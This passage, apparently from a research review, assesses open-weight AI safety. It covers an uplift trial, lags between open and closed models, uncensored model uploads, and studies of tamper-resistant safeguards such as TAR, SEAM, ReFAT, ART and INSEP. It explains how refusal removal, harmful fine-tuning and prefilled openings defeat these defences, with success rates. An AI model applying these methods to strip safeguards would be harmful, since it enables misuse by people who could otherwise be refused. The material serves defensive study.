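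The trial provides little evidence about experts. They might gain more from a model than novices do because they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, or they might gain less because they need less help. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into tasks and simplified some of them. This made success easier than it would be for someone working alone, so the 5% figure is not an estimate of anyone's chance of making a weapon.

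Newer models could change the result in the other direction. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology models, released since the trial, that make fewer errors in sequences and protocols, and they caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. In the trial, novices using mid-2025 models did not succeed in the laboratory to the degree that the models' high scores on written tests would suggest. A safety gap of 0.8 on multiple-choice biology is therefore weak evidence of how much more a person could do with the altered model.

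### How far open models trail closed ones

The trial used closed models from mid-2025. How soon people can get the same abilities without safeguards depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This lag is the time since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's current score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put this lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which scored 337 on a general index of AI capability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days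 behind.

Other estimates cover different abilities. Epoch AI has an index of general capability, and Barry used a version of it to measure hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI compared models on its own hacking tests. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public data from those with private data.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
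|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

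The longer lag on private benchmarks may be more realistic, because developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka notes that companies may also have held stronger closed models privately before release, which would make the true lag longer. Open-weight models have been catching up at hacking, though. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

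These lags measure only capability. Since edits can make open-weight models willing to answer most harmful requests, the lag is roughly the time between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and becoming available without safeguards. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws first. That time can be short, as GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's results on browser exploits within five months of Anthropic announcing that model.

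The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are now well over a year old, which is longer than any lag in the table, so today's leading open-weight models have very probably overtaken them in general ability. Benchmark scores were a poor guide to laboratory performance in that trial, so another trial would be needed to find out whether a novice would do better in a laboratory with one of these newer models.

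### How common modified models are

Few people need to make these edits themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. An earlier study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), covered 8,608 repositories, the online folders where people publish model files. The two counts may have used different criteria, so the smaller, later number doesn't show a decline.

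Neither number is a count of distinct models. The same edited model can appear many times, as compressed versions for different computers or as copies that other people have re-uploaded. The tags also miss edits that nobody labelled, copies that people keep on their own machines, and use through commercial services, some of which launched in 2026.

The counts are even weaker evidence of how much people use these models. One model may have many thousands of users while hundreds of others have almost none, and a person who downloads a model may never run it. A tag is also only the uploader's description. The creator of one altered version of GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, and the creators of another say that it produced working malware in their tests. Such claims are partly advertising, but they show that some creators expect customers to want these abilities.

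Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some of the demand is certainly legitimate. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws, but he also calls the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He thinks determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone makes misuse easier for less determined ones.

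Hugging Face removed one altered version of GLM-5.3 in early October 2026, after its creator marketed it for offensive hacking. Other altered models from the same creator stayed on the site. Removing a model only prevents future downloads from that site.

### Incidents and demonstrations

In all the hacking tests described above, researchers chose the targets, ran the models under controlled conditions and harmed nobody. The tests show what a capable person could do with an open-weight model, but not how often anyone does it.

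There is much less public evidence of real attacks. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of publicly attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate and widespread damage, since the model was freely available and its safeguards were easy to bypass.

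A month without published cases is weak evidence that no misuse took place. That leaves little time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, and for others to discover it, investigate it and publish their findings. Misuse is also harder to trace to open-weight models than to hosted ones, because developers of open-weight models have no usage records to search. Published cases will therefore tend to undercount misuse of open-weight models compared with closed ones.

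Some harmful uses are easier to see because people publish the tools. In June 2026 the publication Transformer, which later ran Stokel-Walker's article, reported that Hugging Face hosted "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images, targeting a former member of Trump's cabinet and other senior American political figures. Because these tools targeted specific people, they are closer to documented misuse than a simulated attack is. But they produce images, so they are evidence about the misuse of openly shared AI in general, not about removing refusals from language models.

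For many crimes, investigators would struggle to show that an edited model was involved. A fraudulent email carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it, and malware can work the same way whether a person, a hosted model or an edited model wrote it. Stronger evidence would have to come from seized computers, criminals' messages or court cases that identify the model and what it contributed.

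## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Developers can't recall released weights, so before release, some researchers try to make the safeguards hard to remove. Ordinary refusal training does not achieve this. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on ten harmful examples undid its refusals for less than $0.20.

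A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives changes to a model's weights or activations. Most attempts to build one have concentrated on fine-tuning, which works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model finds the training text improbable. At each step, the training program computes the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the weights θ would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the other way:

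θ′ = θ − η·g

Here η sets the size of the step. An attacker repeats this step on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Two defences, TAR and SEAM, are designed to defeat this attack. TAR trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests after these steps, while SEAM trains it so that the steps ruin the model.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests. The training program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples as an attacker would, and measures how strongly the copy still tends to refuse. It then adjusts the original model's weights so that the next attacked copy will refuse more readily. The program repeats this many times with different simulated attacks, and the developer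 releases the adjusted original.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average over attacks of L_refuse(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

The first term is the penalty for losing refusals. L_refuse is low when the attacked model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The second term protects ordinary use:

L_keep(θ) = language loss on harmless text + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h_θ(x) stands for the model's activations on a harmless text x, and h₀(x) for the activations before this training began, so the training penalizes changes in how the model processes harmless text. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

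Computing the exact gradient of the first term would require tracing how every original weight affects an entire simulated training run. TAR approximates this gradient by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The refusal version of TAR worked poorly even in the paper that introduced it. After five fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 72.5% for the ordinary model and 63.9% for the TAR model. TAR's reputation comes mainly from another version, which is meant to stop a model from using weapons-related knowledge. After 26 attacks, that version averaged 35.2% on multiple-choice biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing.

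Both versions made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The refusal version lowered its conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The knowledge version lowered its score on questions about unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang designed SEAM around the fact that an attacker wants a model that is both compliant and capable. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_benign the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM measures the angle between them:

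cos(g_harm, g_benign) = (g_harm · g_benign) / (‖g_harm‖ ‖g_benign‖)

When an attacker takes one small step along −g_harm, the loss on harmless text changes by roughly

−η (g_harm · g_benign)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the harmless loss falls, and harmful training leaves the model's general ability intact or even improves it slightly. If they point in opposite directions, the harmless loss rises. For example, with gradients of length one, a cosine of −0.8 and η = 0.1, each step raises it by about 0.08. Training the cosine towards −1 therefore makes each step towards harmful answers also reduce the model's general ability.

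The full loss has three parts:

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_harm, g_benign)

L_unlearn pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to restore them and does more damage to the model in the process. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and without it general ability collapsed during the defence's own training. The exact gradient of the third part, the trap, requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

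The formula controls the angle only at the released weights. An attacker's weights change with every step, so experiments are needed to test whether the trap still holds later in fine-tuning.

SEAM mostly worked as intended in tests by Wang and colleagues. They trained it into Llama 2 7B using half the categories of a harmful-question set called BeaverTails, then attacked the model with the other half. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5.0% to 77.5% and left its average on four general tests at 48.9%. After the same attack, the SEAM model scored zero for harmfulness and averaged 26.6% on the general tests, which is close to guessing on some of them.

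The weakest attack in the same series was more successful, raising the SEAM model's harmfulness to 11.7% while its general ability stayed at 49.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers count a model as compromised when its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its general score exceeds 30%. By that standard this attack narrowly succeeded, although the undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1% under the same attack.

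SEAM impairs ordinary use much less than TAR does. The model's average score on the four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and it could still learn harmless new tasks about as well as before. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test very large models or attacks designed to get around the safeguard while preserving the model's abilities.

### Attacks that need no training

Both defences obstruct training, so they protect a model only if an attacker has to train it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that safety training leaves most dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker may only need to stop the model from withholding that knowledge, rather than teach it new harmful behaviour.

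Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this assumption in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, using two attacks that involve no training. One applied direction removal permanently to the weights, and the other supplied the first words of a compliant response and let the model continue. The researchers trained SEAM and the refusal version of TAR into Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails.

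| Added defence | No attack | Supplied opening | Direction removal | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made the model safer when nobody attacked it but did little against direction removal. This would be expected from its design, because direction removal does not follow the gradient of harmful training and so does not trigger its defence. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, direction removal succeeded 96% of the time with SEAM and 97% without it.

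TAR did better, though the reason is unclear. Kuo and colleagues suggest that its training separates harmful from harmless requests more clearly in the model's activations. It may also have left the model less able to write harmful answers. Their TAR model scored 47.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the original. TAR's advantage was much smaller in a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, where direction removal succeeded on 76% of requests with TAR, 80% with SEAM and 93% with neither.

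*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports an independent test of a self-destructive safeguard on a small Llama model. The test also found large increases in harmful responses after direction removal, and after a malicious system prompt was combined with a prefilled opening to the response.

Tamirisa and colleagues stated that they tested only fine-tuning, so these results do not refute everything claimed for the defences. However, they also described an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights, who would have no reason to stick to fine-tuning.

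### The best of 96 edits

For direction removal, Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 versions of the edit, which differed in where and how strongly it acted. They counted a request as a success if any version produced a harmful answer, so the figures don't describe a single edited model.

This way of counting can turn a weak attack into a strong one. If each edit worked on 4% of requests and the edits succeeded independently, the chance that at least one of 96 would work on a given request would be 1 − 0.96⁹⁶, or about 98%. Real edits to one model tend to succeed and fail on the same requests, so the gain is smaller but still large. With SEAM, one edit chosen at random worked on 4% of BeaverTails requests, at least one of twenty worked on 39%, and at least one of all 96 worked on 73%.

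An attacker can also test the edits on other requests first and keep the single best one. That edit worked on 58% of requests with SEAM but only 6% with TAR, close to the TAR model's 5% with no attack.

The more realistic count depends on who is using the model. Someone with the weights and some patience can run many edited versions and keep whichever answer looks useful, if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who downloads a model that has already been altered normally gets one edit. TAR would have protected well against this second kind of use on BeaverTails, but less well on AdvBench and HarmBench, where the best single edit reached 30% and 40% respectively.

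The paper reports two incompatible success rates against TAR on HarmBench for what it describes as the same search over all 96 edits. The rate is 33% in the main comparison but 77% in two later tables on the number of attempts. The higher figure is more plausible because the later tables show five random edits succeeding on 52% of requests, and a search over all the edits should not do worse than a search over five of them. The 33% is close to the 30% for one random edit, so it might come from a smaller search, but the paper does not explain the difference. If 77% is right, TAR gave only modest protection on HarmBench, where direction removal succeeded on 93% of requests with SEAM and 97% with no added defence. The two AdvBench figures for TAR differ less (62% and 68%), and the BeaverTails figures match.

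The choice of judge matters at least as much. In a separate comparison on BeaverTails, Kuo and colleagues used a different model to decide which answers were harmful. Direction removal succeeded on 99% of requests with no defence, 98% with SEAM and 83% with TAR. The 26% figure is therefore not a stable measure of TAR's strength.

The same comparison included a fine-tuning attack, the kind these defences are designed to stop. It succeeded on 76.6% of requests against the ordinary model, 73.4% against SEAM and 50.4% against TAR. SEAM's poor result may partly reflect how Kuo and colleagues trained it. They used a general set of safety examples, whereas SEAM's creators trained it on BeaverTails questions and tested it on others from the same dataset. Real attackers would not limit themselves to questions like the defender's, so the newer test is probably closer to what a released model would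 face. Kuo and colleagues propose adding simulated direction removal to the training, but none of the defences they tested reduced attack success to the level of an unattacked model.

### Why thousands of steps became hundreds

A review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while tests by other researchers put the best at several hundred. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, and a later version claims hundreds.

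A step count sounds like a property of the model, but it also depends on the attack:

tamper resistance = the fewest steps in which any attack removes the safeguard

A developer can try only some attacks, so the lowest count among them is an upper bound on the true minimum and can be far above it. Averages are even less informative, because an attacker will use whichever method works best.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small choices in testing can hide a weakness. They re-examined the knowledge version of TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. They tested the models that the original researchers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack those researchers said the defences could withstand.

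One problem was that an attack's results can vary by chance. The original RepNoise test presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, so repeating it gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the attack settings, the most successful run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended model. They also repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper, which had reported that two failed completely and one brought accuracy on the biology questions back to about 45%. When they ran each attack five times, the most successful run exceeded 60% for all three.

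Testing a defence against a single run of an attack can make it look more robust than it is. Suppose each run independently has a 30% chance of breaking the defence. A researcher who runs the attack once will find the defence intact 70% of the time and may report it as robust, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of breaking it at least once.

The same attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training program instead of the original researchers' own code. An attack with a slightly different training schedule also succeeded more consistently. TAR had worked partly by making the first few training steps unstable. The gradients were so large that the weights changed abruptly and the model broke, which looked like successful resistance. With the altered schedule, the instability largely disappeared and the model relearned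 the material smoothly. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem while designing TAR, when an earlier form of the loss blocked the attacker for only a few steps. They had also reported that one variety of fine-tuning that takes less compute largely defeated the finished defence, though they did not stress this in their claims.

The first released TAR model still had some of the knowledge the safeguard was meant to remove. The standard test measures only which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, and the model scored 25% on it, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and marked its full written answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues later released a corrected model without this fault, but it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is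 microbiology?".

The original tests also missed much of the damage to the model's ordinary performance. On school mathematics problems, the undefended model scored 74.4%, the first TAR model 1.5% and the corrected one 4.8%. The training was meant to remove one kind of dangerous knowledge, but it apparently also weakened refusals of other harmful requests. On one of two benchmarks, compliance with general harmful requests rose from 22.2% in the undefended model to 58.3% in the first TAR model and 32.2% in the corrected one.

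These findings concern two defences from 2024, and the TAR results concern its knowledge version, so they don't show how many fine-tuning steps refusal training withstands. But they explain why a developer's own figure is usually too high. Developers test a few attacks, often ones they also used to improve the defence, and can mistake a single failure to break the model for proof that nobody can break it.

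### A common test

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such comparisons fairer. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of which used only harmless data. The ninth disturbed the model's internal numbers while it ran. They did not test direction removal.

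For every pairing of model and attack, a program searched through 40 trials for the most effective settings. The result for each model is therefore a maximum:

worst-case score = highest harmfulness after any attack, provided that capability ≥ 0.9 × capability before the attack

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the same three ratings that Yamaguchi and colleagues used. Capability is accuracy on a difficult general knowledge test. The limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant by severely damaging it. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on that test, down from 59%, and its answers would have been of little use.

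Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. For 14 of the 21 models, the most damaging attack trained the model on harmful examples and a jailbreak together. In smaller trials on larger models, fine-tuning on harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B's to 0.93, so size gave no protection.

The score measures a model's behaviour after tampering, not how much the tampering changed it. One Mistral model already scored 0.64 before tampering, and several of the 21 were base models that had not had the later training that usually teaches refusal. For those models, a high final score is weak evidence that a safeguard failed. The Llama models with added defences are the better test, and most did no better than the ordinary version, whose worst-case score was 0.88.

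TAR was a partial exception, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower. But TAR had reduced accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and more lenient marking raised the score to 24%. Because the 10% limit is relative to each model's own starting point, a defence that makes a model much less capable can still look good if only harmfulness is compared. A fair comparison has to include both harmfulness and capability, and Hossain and colleagues report both.

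They then trained seven defences into three models themselves. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences cut the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The researchers used the recommended settings for each defence. When they tuned two of the defences more carefully, full-strength fine-tuning still brought harmfulness to at least 0.82.

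Even this test covers only some of the changes a downloader can make. Tse and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against fine-tuning, steering, compression, merging with other models and several other changes, and report that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range. TamperBench also leaves out methods for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as the training-data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

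The defences helped somewhat against weaker tampering. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its examples harmful, a tuned version of the defence Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, and a tuned version of TAR cut Llama 3 8B's from 0.39 to 0.22. That would help a company that fine-tunes an open model for its own product and doesn't notice a few harmful examples in its data. But an attacker can train for longer on more harmful data, or remove the refusal direction without any training.

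## Safeguards built to survive direction removal

To remove a refusal direction, someone first has to estimate it, usually from a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Researchers have designed defences for both stages. Some train a model to keep refusing after the direction is removed, or to write longer refusals that depend on it less. Others interfere with the estimate, by giving the attacker a false direction or by making the two averages nearly equal. Most of these defences did well in their designers' tests, but several did much worse when Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried more attacks on them in *INSEP*, a paper that also proposes its own defence.

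### Refusing without the direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, trained chat models to refuse while the training program was removing their refusal direction. They call the method ReFAT. Every few steps, the program recomputes the direction from a small sample of requests, because it moves as the weights change. The program then deletes the direction from the model's activations on some of the harmful requests, and adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely anyway. The loss is

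L = p · L_refuse(direction removed) + (1 − p) · L_refuse(no edit) + L_help

Here p is the share of harmful requests on which the program removes the direction, and L_help keeps the model answering harmless requests. A model trained this way has to learn other signs that a request is harmful.

The table shows attack success rates after direction removal, averaged over three judge models. Ordinary refusal training used the same examples but left the direction in place.

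| Model | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The extra refusal examples explain little of the gain in Llama, but well over half of it in Gemma. General knowledge scores changed by less than one point in all three models. In the examples Yu and colleagues print, the defended Llama model still began in the friendly tone the edit produces, then refused. Some text jailbreaks still worked by getting the model to answer in another language or in slang.

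DeepRefusal (Xie et al., 2025) randomly removes the refusal direction during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. Young reports that this cut attack success by about 95%.

Kuo and colleagues designed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) after finding that direction removal worked on models protected against fine-tuning. At each training step, ART tries several versions of direction removal and keeps the one that makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the weights to make those answers less likely under the same edit. A second loss preserves safe responses in the unedited model.

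On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 11%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 99% to 65%. Fine-tuning succeeded on about 77% of requests with or without ART. When ART was combined with TAR, the defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, fine-tuning succeeded on 43% of requests and direction removal on 67%. An attacker could therefore still get answers to about two-thirds of the requests by choosing direction removal.

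### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and begin with stock phrases, so an edit that changes the first few words can undo the whole refusal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on refusals that explain at length why the request is harmful. They aimed to spread the refusal over many tokens. After direction removal, refusal rates fell by at most 10% in these models, compared with 70% to 80% in the ordinary versions.

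That is a large improvement for a simple change to the training data. However, Brugere and colleagues note that the test included only one kind of attack and no competing defences, and they didn't include the method in their own comparison. It is also unclear how much written reasons protect a model, since experiments on gpt-oss-20b, which often writes out its reasons for refusing, gave conflicting results on how well direction removal works.

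### False directions

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026), Truong proposes a decoy defence, which makes the attacker's subtraction yield the wrong direction. As Brugere and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the activations that represent refusal with random substitutes, or aliases, and adjusts the later parts of the network that read them so that the model can still use the signal.

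Muhamed and colleagues (2026) instead add a strong false signal to the network. The attacker finds and deletes that signal, which leaves refusal in place. Young reports that this cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. He also describes a defence that lets the attacker remove refusal but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information. This defence might work better against novices than against experts, who are more likely to spot the mistakes.

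Decoys depend on the attacker estimating a direction in the expected way, so they should not mislead an attacker who edits the weights without estimating a direction.

### Making the two groups overlap

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues developed at JPMorgan Chase, weakens the signal that the attacker's estimate relies on. For each request, they measure how far the model's activation extends along the refusal direction r, which gives one number, r·x. They then compare these numbers for harmful and harmless requests:

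separability = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

Suppose the harmful and harmless requests have means of 4 and 0, and each group has a variance of 1. The separability is 4² / (1 + 1) = 8, and the groups hardly overlap. If training moves the harmful mean to 1, the separability falls to 1² / 2 = 0.5, and many harmful requests look like harmless ones along this direction.

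Shrinking all the activations equally doesn't lower the separability. Halving every activation in the first example would give means of 2 and 0 and variances of 0.25, and the separability would still be 2² / 0.5 = 8. Moving the means closer together or spreading each group out does lower it. In Llama 3.2 1B, training did both, narrowing the gap between the means from 2.13 to 0.09 and raising the standard deviation from 0.39 to 1.33.

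At each training step, the program draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and picks the 64 of each that the current model separates most clearly. It recomputes the direction from these requests and adjusts the weights to make the two groups less separable. Concentrating on the clearest cases makes an attacker less likely to recover a useful direction from a subset of requests that training neglected.

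If this were the only aim, the model might stop distinguishing harmful requests altogether and lose its refusals. The full loss therefore has four parts:

L = λ₁ · d/d₀ + λ₂ · L_refuse + λ₃ · L_comply + λ₄ · L_opening

The first term is the current separability d divided by its starting value d₀. L_refuse is low when the model still gives the original model's refusals to harmful requests, and L_comply is low when it still gives the original answers to harmless ones. The training data leave out requests that the original model handled wrongly, so the new model doesn't learn to repeat those mistakes. L_opening trains the model to refuse even when someone has written a compliant opening for its response. The λs set the relative weights of the four terms.

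Under these losses, the model has to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, so its computation must still distinguish them. But the separability term penalises encoding that difference along r, so refusal has to depend on some other structure, which deleting r does not remove.

A small gap between means can be enough to separate two groups. If the means differ by only 0.1 along another direction, but each group's variance there is 0.0001, the separability is 0.01 / 0.0002 = 50. The attacker's subtraction gives such a direction little weight because the gap is small, although later layers could read it easily.

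Brugere and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one in random pairs. The rate fell from 99.7% before training to 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance, along the direction an attacker would estimate. It was still 99.9% along a direction that also accounted for the spread in each dimension.

Removing that second direction from the defended model had almost no effect. The harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.036, compared with 0.032 after removing the usual direction. In the undefended model, removing the second direction also produced a lower harm score than removing the usual one (0.395 against 0.540), although it separated the requests slightly better. The second direction seems to represent what a request is about, not the decision to refuse. How well a direction separates requests is therefore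 only a rough guide to whether removing it will work. Brugere and colleagues did not identify the structure that carries refusal after training.

They also tested how much each loss contributes, using Qwen2.5 7B. The undefended model's harm score averaged 0.50 across five attacks. Training without using separability lowered it to 0.26, and the full method lowered it to 0.06. About half of the improvement therefore came from fairly ordinary training on refusals, answers and supplied openings. When the researchers dropped L_comply, the harm score fell further, to 0.03, but only 59% of responses were coherent.

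### Seven defences against five attacks

A model that writes gibberish or refuses everything also scores close to zero for harm, so Brugere and colleagues combined harm with measures of usefulness:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − false refusals) × min(1, knowledge after / knowledge before)

Directness is the share of responses that try to answer the question. False refusals are refusals of harmless requests that sound risky, and knowledge is accuracy on a general test. Taking the minimum prevents good results on one measure from hiding bad results on another.

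For example, refusal aliases reduced the average harm score of Gemma 2 2B to 0.007. But only 17% of the model's responses were direct, and its knowledge score was 49% of the original. The combined score was (1 − 0.007) × 0.17 × 0.49, or about 0.08, compared with 0.66 for the model with no defence.

The researchers tested INSEP, ReFAT, ART, refusal aliases and three broader defences. Of the broader defences, representation rerouting diverts the internal activations that lead to harmful answers, latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely while the training program disturbs its activations, and Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers applied each defence to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, except refusal aliases, which they applied to seven because the method did not fit one model's structure.

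Four of the five attacks edited the weights. Two of these removed a single direction in different ways, one removed several directions, and one searched automatically for the most effective edit. The fifth attack supplied a compliant opening. The table gives averages over the models. The last column shows the harm from whichever attack worked best instead of the average harm, since a real attacker would choose that attack.

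| Defence | Average harm | Combined score | Combined score, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

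INSEP had the highest combined score on all eight models when averaged over attacks, and on seven of them against the best attack. Every other defence scored below the undefended model at least once. Latent adversarial training, for example, nearly eliminated harmful answers in Llama 3.2 1B by making it refuse more than 85% of the harmless requests. ART sometimes produced evasions instead of refusals, such as "I'm not sure what you're asking me to do". When the researchers pressed the model to continue after 163 of these replies, it never gave a harmful answer.

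INSEP worked least well on Mistral 7B, where average harm was 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. On Phi-4, it roughly doubled false refusals, from about 10% to 22%.

### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues rank their own method first, but ReFAT, ART and refusal aliases have no public code, so they compared it with versions they had rebuilt from the published descriptions. Their version of ReFAT left models more harmful on average than no defence. On Mistral 7B, it lowered harm from ordinary direction removal only from 0.72 to 0.59, whereas Yu and colleagues had used ReFAT to cut attack success from 85.6% to 21.1%. The two teams used different training data, judges and versions of the attack, and perhaps different releases of the model. Their results differ too much to justify dismissing ReFAT because the rebuilt version did poorly.

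Poor settings are unlikely to explain the whole ranking. The researchers gave five of the defences the same budget of 100 training runs on Qwen2.5 7B to search for better settings. The best combined score was 0.949 for INSEP, 0.763 for representation rerouting, 0.743 for refusal aliases, 0.730 for ART and 0.398 for ReFAT, compared with 0.503 for no defence. These averages can mislead, because ordinary direction removal still raised the rerouting model's harm score to 0.824 despite its second-highest combined score.

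One of the five attacks also favours INSEP, because it supplies a compliant opening and INSEP trains specifically against such openings, though with different wording from the test. ART has similar training, but the other defences do not. Leaving this attack out hardly changes the result. INSEP's average score falls to 0.789, and ART is next best at 0.540.

A more serious limitation is that the attackers estimated their directions from the same public datasets that INSEP trained on. Brugere and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.2 1B with requests from another dataset, and harm was 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. The result is encouraging, but it covers one small model and one kind of attack.

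When an attacker could adapt to INSEP by estimating the direction at several points in the prompt, worst-case harm on the same model rose to 0.328, compared with 0.795 with no defence. Training INSEP on all those points brought it back down to 0.133. The researchers did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to search the defended model for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models. They say that INSEP makes attacks harder but not impossible.

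The main comparison also leaves out harmful fine-tuning, on the grounds that it is a separate threat and does not distinguish between the defences. In a small side test on Llama 3.2 1B, the INSEP model's harm score after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning was 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. All seven defences scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four did worse than it. INSEP may stop people who know only how to remove a direction, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can get past it.

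### Do newer releases resist better?

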